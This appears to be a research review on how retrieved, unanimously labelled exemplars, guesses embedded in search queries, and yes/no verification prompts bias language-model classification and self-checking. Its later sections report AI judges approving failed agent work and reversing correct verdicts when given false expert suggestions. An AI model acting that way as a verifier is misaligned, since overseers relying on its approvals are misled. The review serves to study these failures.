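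The method rewrites the exemplars' labels. The label "dog" on a picture becomes "dog, not cat, not fish", so a store with no fish still has examples of things that aren't fish. The model then answers all the yes/no label questions about the new input in one response. If it answers yes for exactly one label, the system accepts that label. If it answers yes for several, the system prompts it again to choose among them. If it answers no for all of them, the system prompts it with the original question and allows every label. On SST-5 this took 267 tokens per text, compared with 189 for plain nearest neighbours.

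Wang and colleagues present the rewriting as a way to turn an incomplete store into a complete one. That can't explain the gain when the store has only one label. Every exemplar is then marked yes for that label and no for all the others, so the set is as unanimous as before. In the running example, "praise" would become "praise, not complaint" in all five exemplars.

The benefit must come from somewhere else, perhaps from making the model consider each label separately. Leaving out the yes/no questions lowered SST-5 accuracy by 12.4 points on average, and leaving out the final choice lowered it by 13.2, so both steps contribute. The experiments measured accuracy, not confidence, so they don't show whether a model that sees only one label becomes too sure of it, or whether the yes/no questions would prevent that.

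### The query already contains a guess

In every case so far, the search used only the new message. A developer might also include the suggested answer in the query, hoping to find precedents for it. The query "Great, it updated itself again. Praise" would probably score higher against messages that contain words of praise, so the suggested answer would influence which examples are retrieved to check it. Only this cause closely matches the psychologists' idea of a biased search.

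The clearest evidence comes from agents that search for documents. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked agents about invented people and events so that they couldn't answer from memory. For each question, the collection held three short documents supporting the right answer, three supporting a wrong one, and others on unrelated topics. An agent could search and open documents up to eight times in total. In one condition, the user only asked the question. In another, the user also suggested the wrong answer, said they were unsure of it, and asked the agent to check it.

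The wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 points. Three Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, showed no detectable loss. The researchers excluded a tenth model, Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing. For the other six models, the table shows the percentage of all questions for which a search returned a document supporting the right answer and the percentage for which the agent opened one, first without the guess and then with it.

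| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned counter-evidence | Agent opened counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 |

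The two GPT models failed mainly at the search. Luna put the guessed name into 79 per cent of its queries, up from 14 per cent. Because the search tool ranked documents by matching keywords, this shifted the results towards documents that mention the name, and the agent saw less evidence against the guess. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect reflects a preference for confirming evidence and how much is a side effect of typing the name.

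Qwen3-Next's results usually included the opposing documents, but it often didn't open them. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku mostly opened them and still answered wrongly more often. After opening counter-evidence, MiniMax gave a wrong answer that mentioned the guessed name in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent when nobody had suggested a name.

Xiao and Yu then told some of the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Sol opened counter-evidence 39.5 points more often and gained 40.0 points of accuracy, recovering almost all it had lost. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points of accuracy but opened hardly any more counter-evidence. MiniMax opened 7.0 points more and became 10.5 points less accurate. A second instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate, lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 12.5 points. These tests were exploratory and covered only a few models, but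 they suggest that one-sided search may not be the only problem to fix.

In self-verification, the model makes the guess. Xiao and Yu tested something closer to this by asking agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by less than ten points in either direction, and the change was statistically detectable for only one model, GLM-5. The 43.5-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of a model's own guess. The comparison doesn't show that models trust users more than themselves, because the planted hypothesis was always wrong, while an agent's own could be right or wrong.

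A slanted query doesn't always lead to a slanted verdict. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system that has a model write imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim, then searches for real text that resembles them. They told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or treated it evenly, and ran all three versions on 500 claims. Of all the documents found by any two versions, only 42 to 56 per cent were found by both.

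The final verdicts changed little. With supportive articles, the share of claims that the system judged "supported" rose by 4 percentage points and the share it judged "refuted" fell by 4. With the other two versions, no verdict's share changed by more than 0.8 points. However, verdicts that flipped in opposite directions would cancel out in these totals. The model also refused to write at least one of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims, so the supportive slant was incomplete. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the verifier may have relied on a few key documents, or that different documents had much the same message.

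Both studies retrieved documents about the question under review, which can state the answer outright. A labelled exemplar concerns someone else's message and bears on the new one only by analogy. In both cases, a guess in the query can change which items the search returns. The fact-checking system used embeddings as well as keywords, so this effect doesn't seem confined to keyword search. The changes in accuracy and verdicts can't be assumed to apply to labelled exemplars, because nobody has measured them there.

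A developer can check whether the query's wording is the cause by searching with the message alone, then with "praise" added, then with "complaint" added. If the retrieved labels change to match the added word, their agreement comes from the query's wording and is weak evidence about the message.

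## How strongly do unanimous labels move a model, and how does it happen inside the network?

Early experiments gave different results on how much the labels in a prompt, such as five "praise" labels, affect a model's output, partly because researchers chose their exemplars in different ways.

### Copying from a close match

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) attributed most of the benefit of examples to showing a model what the inputs look like and which labels exist. Models kept up to 95 per cent of the benefit when they were given only inputs or only labels, as long as the format was right. On this view, five praise labels mainly indicate that "praise" is an allowed answer.

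In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) tested how randomly labelled exemplars affect GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Random labels did little harm when the exemplars were drawn at random, but made the model much less accurate when the exemplars were the test input's nearest neighbours. They named this the copying effect, in which a model's answer is strongly biased towards the label of any exemplar that closely resembles the new input.

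In one test of how strong the effect could get, the exemplars included the test input itself, with either the right label or a wrong one. On a set of customer reviews, GPT-J repeated that label 91 per cent of the time when the label was right and 74 per cent when it was wrong. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94 and 82 per cent.

The wrong-label figures are better evidence of copying, because GPT-J classified about 84 per cent of these reviews correctly with ordinary exemplars and so would usually have matched a right label anyway. It would have matched a wrong label only about 16 per cent of the time, and the planted copy raised this to 74 per cent. However, Lyu and colleagues scored each label by how probable the review was after it, instead of how probable the label was after the review. A model can do well on this measure by reciting a text it has just seen, so an ordinary prompt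 might produce less copying.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, ran a similar test with ordinary scoring. They put copies of a film review among ten exemplars and averaged the results over Llama and Falcon models. The models didn't always repeat the review's label when the prompt contained one copy, but they always did when it contained four, even when the researchers had swapped the meanings of "positive" and "negative" throughout the prompt.

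Kossen and colleagues consider this reasonable, because one example may be mislabelled but four that agree probably aren't. That holds if the four labels were separate decisions, but not if they are copies of one decision.

The same experiments suggest that labels do matter. Random labels usually reduced the probability that the models gave to the right answer, even where accuracy barely changed. The largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, did worse with random labels on all nine datasets. It also followed swapped labels well. On film reviews, with up to 140 examples, it scored only 2 points lower with swapped labels than with normal ones, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 34 points lower.

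With fewer exemplars, a model can fail to follow either the prompt or its prior knowledge consistently. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight film reviews with swapped labels. Its accuracy on new reviews was 47 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when the labels were normal. The exemplars included both labels, so the result shows the effect of contradicting a model's knowledge but not the effect of giving every exemplar the same label.

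### Real neighbours with their real labels

Planted copies and swapped labels are artificial, since a company's retrieved messages would differ from the new message and would mostly have the right labels. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) tested a setup much closer to the company's in *The Alchemy of Thought*. They retrieved the nearest neighbours of each text, kept the true labels, and compared three language models with a simple vote among the same neighbours.

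Their prompts with one exemplar are especially useful because a single label is always unanimous, so voting means copying that label. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Copying the neighbour's label | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 85 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 68 | 92 | 80 | 94 |
| Offensive posts (SemEval-2019) | 39 | 58 | 51 | 49 |

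On film reviews, the neighbour had the wrong label 32 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right on 92 per cent of all reviews. Reviews whose neighbour had the right label can account for at most 68 of those 92 points, so at least 24 must come from the misleading cases. The model was therefore right on at least three-quarters of the misleading cases (24 of 32). By the same calculation, Qwen was right on at least four-fifths of them and Llama on at least three-eighths.

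On news topics, accuracy can't show whether the models copied the label or reached the same answer independently. Across datasets, the models agreed with the vote more often when the exemplars were relevant to the new text. When relevance was low, they did better than the vote, probably because they relied on what they had learned in training.

Adding more exemplars didn't make the models follow the exemplars' vote on film reviews. With ten exemplars, the vote scored 72 per cent and the three models 90 to 93. Narnoli and Surdeanu didn't report separate results for sets of ten that all shared one label, and modern models are good at judging film reviews without any help. The customer's "Great, it updated itself again" is a harder case, because a model already split 60/40 has much less prior knowledge to weigh against five labels.

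### Eight exemplars and one label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports the most direct test of unanimous labels. It used six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, which were trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. In the main task, each prompt contained eight labeled examples followed by a new description of a dog. Each example paired a short description with an animal label, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog". The labels were either balanced between "dog" and "cat" or all "cat". An answer counted as correct if the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

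| Model | Accuracy with balanced labels | Accuracy with eight "cat" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53% | 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 56% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 0% |

The models did no better when Liu reversed the labels or changed the punctuation. Liu also tested three of them with the label pairs positive/negative, hot/cold and big/small, and accuracy stayed below 15 per cent in every case. Doubling the exemplars to sixteen left Pythia-1B's accuracy at 0 per cent.

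The collapse is clearest in Qwen3-8B, because four of the other models scored only 51 to 60 per cent with balanced labels, and their scores varied greatly between runs. Without any exemplars, Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B got 90 to 100 per cent right, so even balanced exemplars considerably reduced the smallest models' accuracy. The gap between balanced and unanimous labels was widest for Qwen3-8B, and Liu also concludes from this that larger models fixate more. But accuracy can't fall below zero, so most of that difference comes from Qwen3-8B's better score with balanced labels.

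In a version with four animals, unanimous labels reduced accuracy to 0 per cent in all three models tested. Liu also reports the probability each model assigned to the right answer, "dog", shown here in per cent.

| Labels on the eight exemplars | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat, bird and fish equally | 32.7 | 56.3 | 82.0 |
| Cat, bird and fish only | 3.5 | 34.5 | 40.9 |
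| Cat only | 4.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

For Qwen3-8B, the odds of the right answer fell from 4.6:1 in favour to 82:1 against, about a 375-fold change. The running example used an invented shift of 36-fold.

Whether this is an error depends partly on whether the exemplars labelled "cat" all described cats, which the paper doesn't state. If they did, the labels were correct but irrelevant, and the models ignored a plain description of a dog. If some described dogs, the prompt showed dogs labelled "cat", and to that extent the models were following it. Liu calls the exemplars in one comparison prompt "correct-label demos", which suggests that those in the unanimous prompts were not all correct. The Pythia runs also reshuffled one pool of eight descriptions. If the balanced and unanimous prompts shared that pool, about half of the unanimous labels were wrong.

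Retrieved exemplars should normally have the right labels, which makes them less contradictory than Liu's may have been. They also resemble the new input, whereas Liu didn't select exemplars by similarity. The closest earlier test with true labels is by Long and colleagues, whose sets of exemplars from the wrong class did less damage than Liu's.

### One exemplar that disagrees

Liu also varied how many of the eight labels were "cat". Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42 per cent with seven "cat" labels to 0 per cent with eight, a drop Liu describes as nearly discontinuous.

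In another of Liu's results, one correct "dog" exemplar among seven labelled "cat" raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent when it came last, just before the new description, but had no effect when it came first. An average of 42 per cent may therefore mean that the dissenting exemplar came late enough to change the answer in about two-fifths of the prompts, rather than that the model was uncertain in every prompt.

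Order matters in larger models too. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of examples with normal and swapped labels, and varied which kind came first. Most models' predictions leaned towards the labels nearer the end. A retrieval system that lists its results from most to least similar therefore puts the weakest match last, where it has the most influence. If the store did return one sarcastic complaint, its effect could depend on whether it was listed first or fifth.

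Label order has effects beyond the preference for recent labels. When Liu strictly alternated the labels (cat, dog, cat, dog and so on), Pythia models of 1 billion parameters or more were 72 to 81 points less accurate on dogs than when the same labels were shuffled. The sequence ended in "dog", so a simple preference for recent labels should have helped. Instead, the models seem to have continued the pattern by answering "cat". A row of eight identical labels is an even simpler pattern to continue.

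### Which words count as answers

Some of this effect comes from models learning which words they may use. In one condition, Liu labelled the exemplars with a mixture of five nonsense words: foo, bar, vex, nit and orb. The models put 42 to 67 per cent of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2 per cent on "dog". When every label was "foo", they put more than 92 per cent on "foo".

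Liu concludes that models treat the words in the label slot, where each exemplar's label appears, as a complete list of permitted answers. When the labels are unanimous, that list has only one entry. This conclusion fits the prompts, which contained no instruction and never named the possible labels. After eight exemplars with a nonsense word following the colon, another nonsense word was a reasonable prediction.

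The four-animal results fit the idea of a complete list less well. When the exemplars used "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog", Llama and Qwen3-8B still gave "dog" 34.5 and 40.9 per cent of their probability and chose it in 44 and 46 per cent of cases. When the exemplars used only "cat", they never chose "dog". At least in these two models, then, omitting a label makes it less likely to be chosen, and using only one label in the exemplars reduces that likelihood much further.

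Exemplars can also determine the form of an answer separately from its content. When Liu labelled exemplars "very positive" or "very negative", the probability that an answer began with "very" rose from almost zero to between 0.74 and 0.98, whichever of these labels the set contained. The models then continued with "positive" about 80 to 86 per cent of the time after sets labelled only "very positive", compared with 5 to 17 per cent after sets labelled only "very negative".

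The company's prompts name the allowed answers, so this part of the effect should mostly disappear, but any pull towards the more frequent label would remain.

### Can calibration remove the effect?

If the exemplars push every answer towards one label, it should be possible to measure that push and subtract it. Contextual calibration does this by keeping the exemplars but replacing the new message with an empty input such as "N/A". It then divides each label's probability for the real message by its probability for the empty one, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

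calibrated P(label) ∝ P(label given the message) / P(label given "N/A")

Suppose that, given the five praise exemplars, the model assigns "praise" a probability of 0.90 for the empty input "N/A" and 0.96 for the customer's message. The odds for praise are then 9:1 for the empty input and 24:1 for the message. Dividing the message's odds by the empty input's odds leaves 2.7:1, a probability of 73 per cent.

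Liu tried calibration on Pythia-1B after unanimous labels had reduced its accuracy to zero on three tasks. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent on arithmetic and 60 per cent on cats and dogs, but stayed at zero on a negation task. The model scored only 56 per cent on cats and dogs with balanced labels, so the 40 points still missing after calibration are weak evidence for what Liu takes them to show, a deeper fixation that calibration can't correct. The negation result is better evidence that some fixation remains after calibration, although Liu gives no balanced-label score for that task.

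Kossen and colleagues found that calibration rarely improved predictions and sometimes made them worse. They used many more examples, with random or swapped labels instead of unanimous ones.

### Looking inside the network

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector for every token, and the last token's vector after the final layer determines the probabilities of the next token. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and the ones before it, then combines information from them in proportion to those weights.

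Activation patching is a way to find which of these parts produce a particular answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some internal values from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first run's answer moves towards the second's. The usual score is

recovery = (P after patching − P in the first run) / (P in the second run − P in the first run)

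Liu applied this to Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. Both prompts contained the same dog description, but the first had eight "cat" labels and the second had control labels. Copying the attention output at the last token in layers 7, 10 and 11 from the second prompt to the first raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the control prompt's 0.443. Liu puts the recovery at 98 per cent. Of the 560 possible sets of three layers, only one did better, and the average set recovered 18 per cent.

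Four of the model's 128 attention heads were enough to recover 88 per cent of the effect. But switching off the heads that most strongly promoted "cat" didn't bring "dog" back, and it reduced accuracy with control labels. Other heads can apparently promote "cat" too, and the ones switched off seem to promote labels in general, not only unanimous ones. In Llama-3.2-1B the effect was more spread out, and it took five layers to recover 89 per cent.

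Patching shows where in the network the labels affect the answer, but it can't show that the model identified "dog" independently of the label, because the copied values come from a prompt that also contained the label "dog".

To study how this happens inside the network, Liu used the logit lens, which gives a rough picture of what the model would answer if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The lens converts the last token's vector after that layer into word probabilities, as the model normally does after the final layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the lens favoured "dog" on nearly every item at layers 9 to 11, whether the exemplar labels were unanimous or balanced. By layer 14, accuracy in the unanimous condition had fallen to zero. Liu concludes that the middle layers encode the right answer and later layers override it.

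If so, the rival answer would still exist inside the model after it had vanished from the output. But the evidence isn't strong enough to establish this, because all the test items in this analysis described dogs. If the middle layers leaned towards "dog" whatever the description said, the logit lens would show 100 per cent accuracy without the model having understood the descriptions. Liu also tested "dog" labels with descriptions of cats, but checked only the final answers, without using the logit lens. Applying the lens to those descriptions would settle the question.

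Accuracy also fell in the later layers when the labels were balanced, from about 100 per cent in the middle layers to 49 per cent at the end, so unanimous labels aren't the only cause of the drop, though they make it worse.

### Four explanations

The oldest of the main theories describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference about the task. The model infers which rule most probably produced the examples and applies it. According to Liu, who attributes this theory to Xie and colleagues, unanimous labels would be strong evidence for the rule "always give this label".

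In the Bayesian theory, the effect of unanimous labels depends on whether they are correct. Eight correctly labelled cats fit the rule "name the animal" as well as the rule "always answer cat", so they don't favour either, whereas a dog labelled "cat" fits only "always answer cat". The theory therefore explains a model's collapse to one answer much better when the examples are mislabelled than when they are correct. Five messages correctly labelled "praise" shouldn't lead a Bayesian model to conclude that every message is praise, though they could still be evidence that the message being checked is praise, because they resemble it.

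The order effects are a bigger problem for the theory than Liu's objection to it. One correctly labelled dog rules out "always answer cat" wherever it appears, yet it made no difference at the start of the prompt. Liu argues that mixed nonsense labels correspond to no sensible task, so a Bayesian model should ignore them and return to "dog". This isn't convincing, because "answer with one of these odd words" is itself a possible task.

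A second theory relies on induction heads, attention heads that copy from earlier text. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) says they help a model that has seen X followed by Y to predict Y when X appears again. In Liu's prompts, a colon comes before every label, so a head that attends to the words after earlier colons finds "cat" eight times. This would explain why the description of a dog made so little difference. It would also explain the mixed nonsense labels if the heads copied a little from each one, and Liu proposes a broader version of this idea.

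趙 and 井之上 object in *Beyond the Induction Circuit* that copying alone can't produce a label that the exemplars never use. This objection applies to the prompts in which Llama and Qwen3-8B chose "dog" almost half the time, although no exemplar had that label. When they did, the models must have used what they knew about dogs.

Other researchers describe label words as anchors. In the early layers, each label word gathers information about its own exemplar, and in later layers the model uses those label words to form its answer at the last token. Liu accepts this as part of the mechanism but argues that it doesn't predict that a right answer would form and later disappear. That argument depends on the uncertain logit-lens result. In a related proposal by Cho, Kato and colleagues, the model first encodes every input, including the new one, with enough information to solve the task, so it could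 represent the new message's meaning before the labels take effect.

Yu and Ananiadou add an account of how the last token chooses among the label words. They gave Llama-7B and GPT-J exemplars with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", and found 12 important heads in each model. Disabling them reduced average accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 per cent. In these heads, one pair of matrices extracts the label from each label position, and another pair measures how similar each exemplar is to the new input. The output is a weighted sum,

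o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

where vᵢ carries the label of exemplar i and the attention weight αᵢ is larger for more similar exemplars. (The full sum also includes the other tokens in the prompt.) A label's influence is therefore the total weight of all its exemplars. When Yu and Ananiadou removed one of the "foo" exemplars, attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose. They attribute the preference for recent labels to the way the model encodes position, which raises the weights of later exemplars.

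This account predicts that if all five exemplars are praise, all the attention that goes to labels will go to "praise", even when the best match is poor. This is because attention weights depend on how similar each exemplar is to the input compared with the others, not on whether any of them is a good match. Adding an equally similar complaint would shift a sixth of that attention to the complaint's label, or two-sevenths if the complaint had double the weight of each praise exemplar. A head can also attend to other parts of the prompt, so a poor match needn't always have a large effect.

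Similarity matching also fits Narnoli and Surdeanu's finding that models agreed slightly more with a vote among neighbours than with logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on the same exemplars. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini so often rejected a wrong label. The labels "foo" and "bar" in Yu and Ananiadou's experiment have no meaning, so the models could only get the answer from the prompt. With real labels, a model can add its own reading of the message. The anchor and similarity-matching theories are partly compatible, since anchors concern where the model stores label information and similarity matching concerns how the model weighs it.

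### How far do these results carry over to verification?

Most systems that check answers use models trained to follow instructions, in a chat format. When Liu gave two such models plain text, they behaved much like base models, and unanimous labels lowered their accuracy by 52 to 87 points. In their normal chat format, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost only 18 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with unanimous wrong labels than with balanced ones, which is hard to interpret. The near-zero scores of the base models are therefore a poor guide to how a deployed system would behave.

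Verification also changes what the model has to write. In Liu's prompts, the exemplars and the answer use the same words, so the model can give a wrong answer just by copying "cat". In the company's verification prompt, the exemplars are labeled "praise" but the model must answer "True" or "False", so copying "praise" wouldn't raise P(True). For the five labels to raise it, the model has to connect them with the suggested label, and Liu didn't test that step.

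Some systems put verdicts in the exemplars. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to judge answers to questions about videos. Each prompt contained four earlier answers, each with a Yes or No verdict. The researchers used the same 200 test answers throughout and changed only the exemplars. Human annotators accepted 56.5 per cent of these test answers.

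| Yes verdicts among the four exemplars | Answers accepted by the judge |
|---|---|
| One | 58.0% |
| Two (two different sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% |
| Three | 86.0% |

When shown three exemplars with Yes verdicts, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only 7. The result was similar on a second dataset, where the judge accepted 83.0 per cent of answers and people accepted 63.5 per cent. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards Yes, so exemplars favouring Yes strengthened that lean, while those favouring No only cancelled it.

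Only one set had three Yes verdicts, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Single-exemplar prompts showed an effect in the same direction, with judges that saw one Yes accepting more answers than judges that saw one No, by 5 points on one dataset and 7 on the other. None of the four-exemplar sets was unanimous, but the results suggest that mixed labels can also distort a judge's verdicts, and much more strongly in one direction than the other.

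When a model gives every input the same label, one-sided exemplars may not be the cause. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a single exemplar made Phi-4 give the same answer throughout a dataset of sentence pairs, but other models didn't collapse this way. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes models that settle on one label even when the exemplars are perfectly balanced. Unlike the models discussed so far, these fill in a passage gradually instead of writing it from left to right.

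Training can make a model more likely to copy from its prompt. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate using examples in the prompt. To test for blind copying, they shuffled the translations so that none matched the sentence beside it. Models trained with the most similar examples copied more from these scrambled prompts than models trained with random ones. Such prompts would never occur in practice, so the test shows a tendency rather than an error rate. It still suggests that a company should be somewhat cautious about fine-tuning its verifier on retrieved neighbours.

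There is much less evidence about large models. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to infer students' learning styles from their conversations with an AI. With exemplars in the prompt, GPT-4o recognised 112 of 114 "sensing" learners but none of the 39 "intuitive" ones, while Gemini recognised 108 sensing learners and 4 intuitive ones. Both models were more biased towards "sensing" than they had been without exemplars. On another pair of styles, exemplars reversed the direction of GPT-4o's bias. Exemplars can therefore make a large model more one-sided, but these comparisons don't show whether one-sided labels were the reason.

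No published test seems to have given the leading models of 2026 examples that all share one label, and the likely result isn't obvious. Kossen and colleagues found that larger models responded more strongly to the labels in their prompts, which might make them easier to mislead. But GPT-4o-mini usually rejected a neighbour's label when it was wrong, at least on film reviews, where the right answer was fairly clear from the text. The untested case is a large model that is unsure of the answer and sees several similar messages whose shared label is correct for them but wrong for the message it has to classify.

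## What does the act of verifying add?

Even without exemplars, a verification prompt differs from an open question because it contains a proposed answer, asks for a yes or a no, and may let the model reason before it gives a verdict. If any of these makes a model more likely to approve the answer, part of the 0.96 for praise in the running example came from the check itself rather than the five labels.

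### Is the check worth anything?

A check is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's first pass did. Phalod tested this without exemplars on five open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (hard school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each model chose the option it assigned the highest probability, then checked that option with P(True).

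Phalod compared P(True) with two scores that need no second prompt, the average and the sum of the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. These two scores are identical for a single-token label. The sum usually did better, so the table shows it beside P(True). The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

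| Model | ARC: sum | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

P(True) did better than the sum on the science questions for Phi-2 and both Qwen models, but worse on TruthfulQA for all five models. The choice of score matters for a system that accepts answers above a threshold. If at most 10 per cent of the answers accepted from Qwen 7B may be wrong, the system can accept 46 per cent of the science answers with P(True) and 33 per cent with the sum. On TruthfulQA, it can accept 0.3 per cent with P(True) and 12 per cent with the sum.

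Phalod suggests that a model may catch a slip in its reasoning but not a false belief, because the check relies on the same belief. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation. If it's right, the sarcastic message is similar to the TruthfulQA questions, because a model that tends to read "great" as praise will probably read it the same way during the check.

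A score can rank answers better and still give worse probabilities. For Qwen 7B on the science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.17 with the averaged score and 0.24 with P(True). TinyLlama answered only 28 per cent of the questions correctly, and its gap rose from 0.08 to 0.54. Its error figures are what one would expect if it gave almost every answer a P(True) of about 0.82.

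That looks like a strong lean towards approval, but the True/False question doesn't always produce one. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and found that, without exemplars, it was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5.

### Do verifiers lean towards yes?

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) report what they call "agreement bias", a tendency to approve failed attempts, in models that read images as well as text. The models judged whether AI agents had completed about 1,300 tasks on websites and desktop computers, such as putting the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart. Scripts that could inspect the final state supplied the correct verdicts.

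There is also good evidence for the opposite. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, had GPT-4 check solutions to formal problems. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two linked points may share a colour. In Blocksworld, the solver plans how to rearrange stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with its terms replaced by unrelated words. The table combines results from both papers.

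| Verifier and task | Correct work approved | Wrong work approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, web and desktop tasks | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, web and desktop tasks | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning, web and desktop tasks | 86% | 22% |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 85% | 19% |
| GPT-4, Game of 24 | 79% | 10% |
| GPT-4, graph colouring | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid solutions and approved wrong ones slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no evidence that a solution was correct. When GPT-4 revised its own answers after checking them, accuracy fell from 16 to 2 per cent. In ordinary Blocksworld, where it approved most valid plans, the same procedure raised accuracy from 40 to 55 per cent.

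The type of task may explain the difference. A single broken rule is enough to reject a colouring, and Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 often invented one, for example by citing links that weren't in the graph. In an agent's long record of sensible-looking clicks, a verifier can find many things to approve of and may miss the one step that was left out. Labelling a customer's message seems closer to the web tasks, because there is no rule to break and either label is easy to defend. That makes the company's verifier more likely to lean towards yes, though nobody has measured this for this kind of labelling. The models tested are also older, and the strongest of them, GPT-5, approved the least failed work on the web and desktop tasks.

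### What the yes/no format does

One comparison by Andrade and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the yes/no format. Their standard verifier chose between success, partial success and failure, with partial success counting as failure. When they removed the middle option, the verifier approved 64 per cent of failed web attempts instead of 53 per cent, while its approval of successful ones stayed at 90 per cent. On desktop tasks, wrong approvals rose only from 37 to 39 per cent. At least on the web tasks, the model approved some doubtful cases because it no longer had a middle option. The company could offer "could be either" as a third answer, although an extra option that works for half-finished tasks may not work for sarcasm.

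A yes/no question also doesn't make the model choose between labels. If the system suggests praise and complaint separately, the model may approve both, so a high P(True) for praise isn't necessarily evidence against complaint. Asking about every label addresses this problem and may be one reason the yes/no method for incomplete stores, described earlier, improved accuracy.

### What a suggestion does

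The clearest evidence on suggestions comes from *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026). Its judges received the full record of another agent's work, along with tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the tasks came from five datasets with reliable automatic checks.

Each judge first assessed an item three times, and its majority answer counted as its verdict. It then assessed the item three more times with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. This false claim overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. A much weaker remark, from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work, still overturned about 10 per cent.

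The judges followed the suggestion in both directions, and on four of the five datasets, suggestions more easily got them to fail good work than to pass bad work. So a suggestion biases a judge toward agreeing with whoever made it, rather than toward approving the work under review. In self-verification, agreeing means approving, because the suggestion is the answer under review.

Brown and colleagues then varied the wording of the note for Sonnet 4.6, using a finer measure in which the judge marked the kinds of error it saw. Asserting that an error was present had far more effect than telling the judge to check for it. Notes that said "definitely" affected the judge more than notes that said "might", and notes attributed to an expert affected it more than notes attributed to an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of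 the same length.

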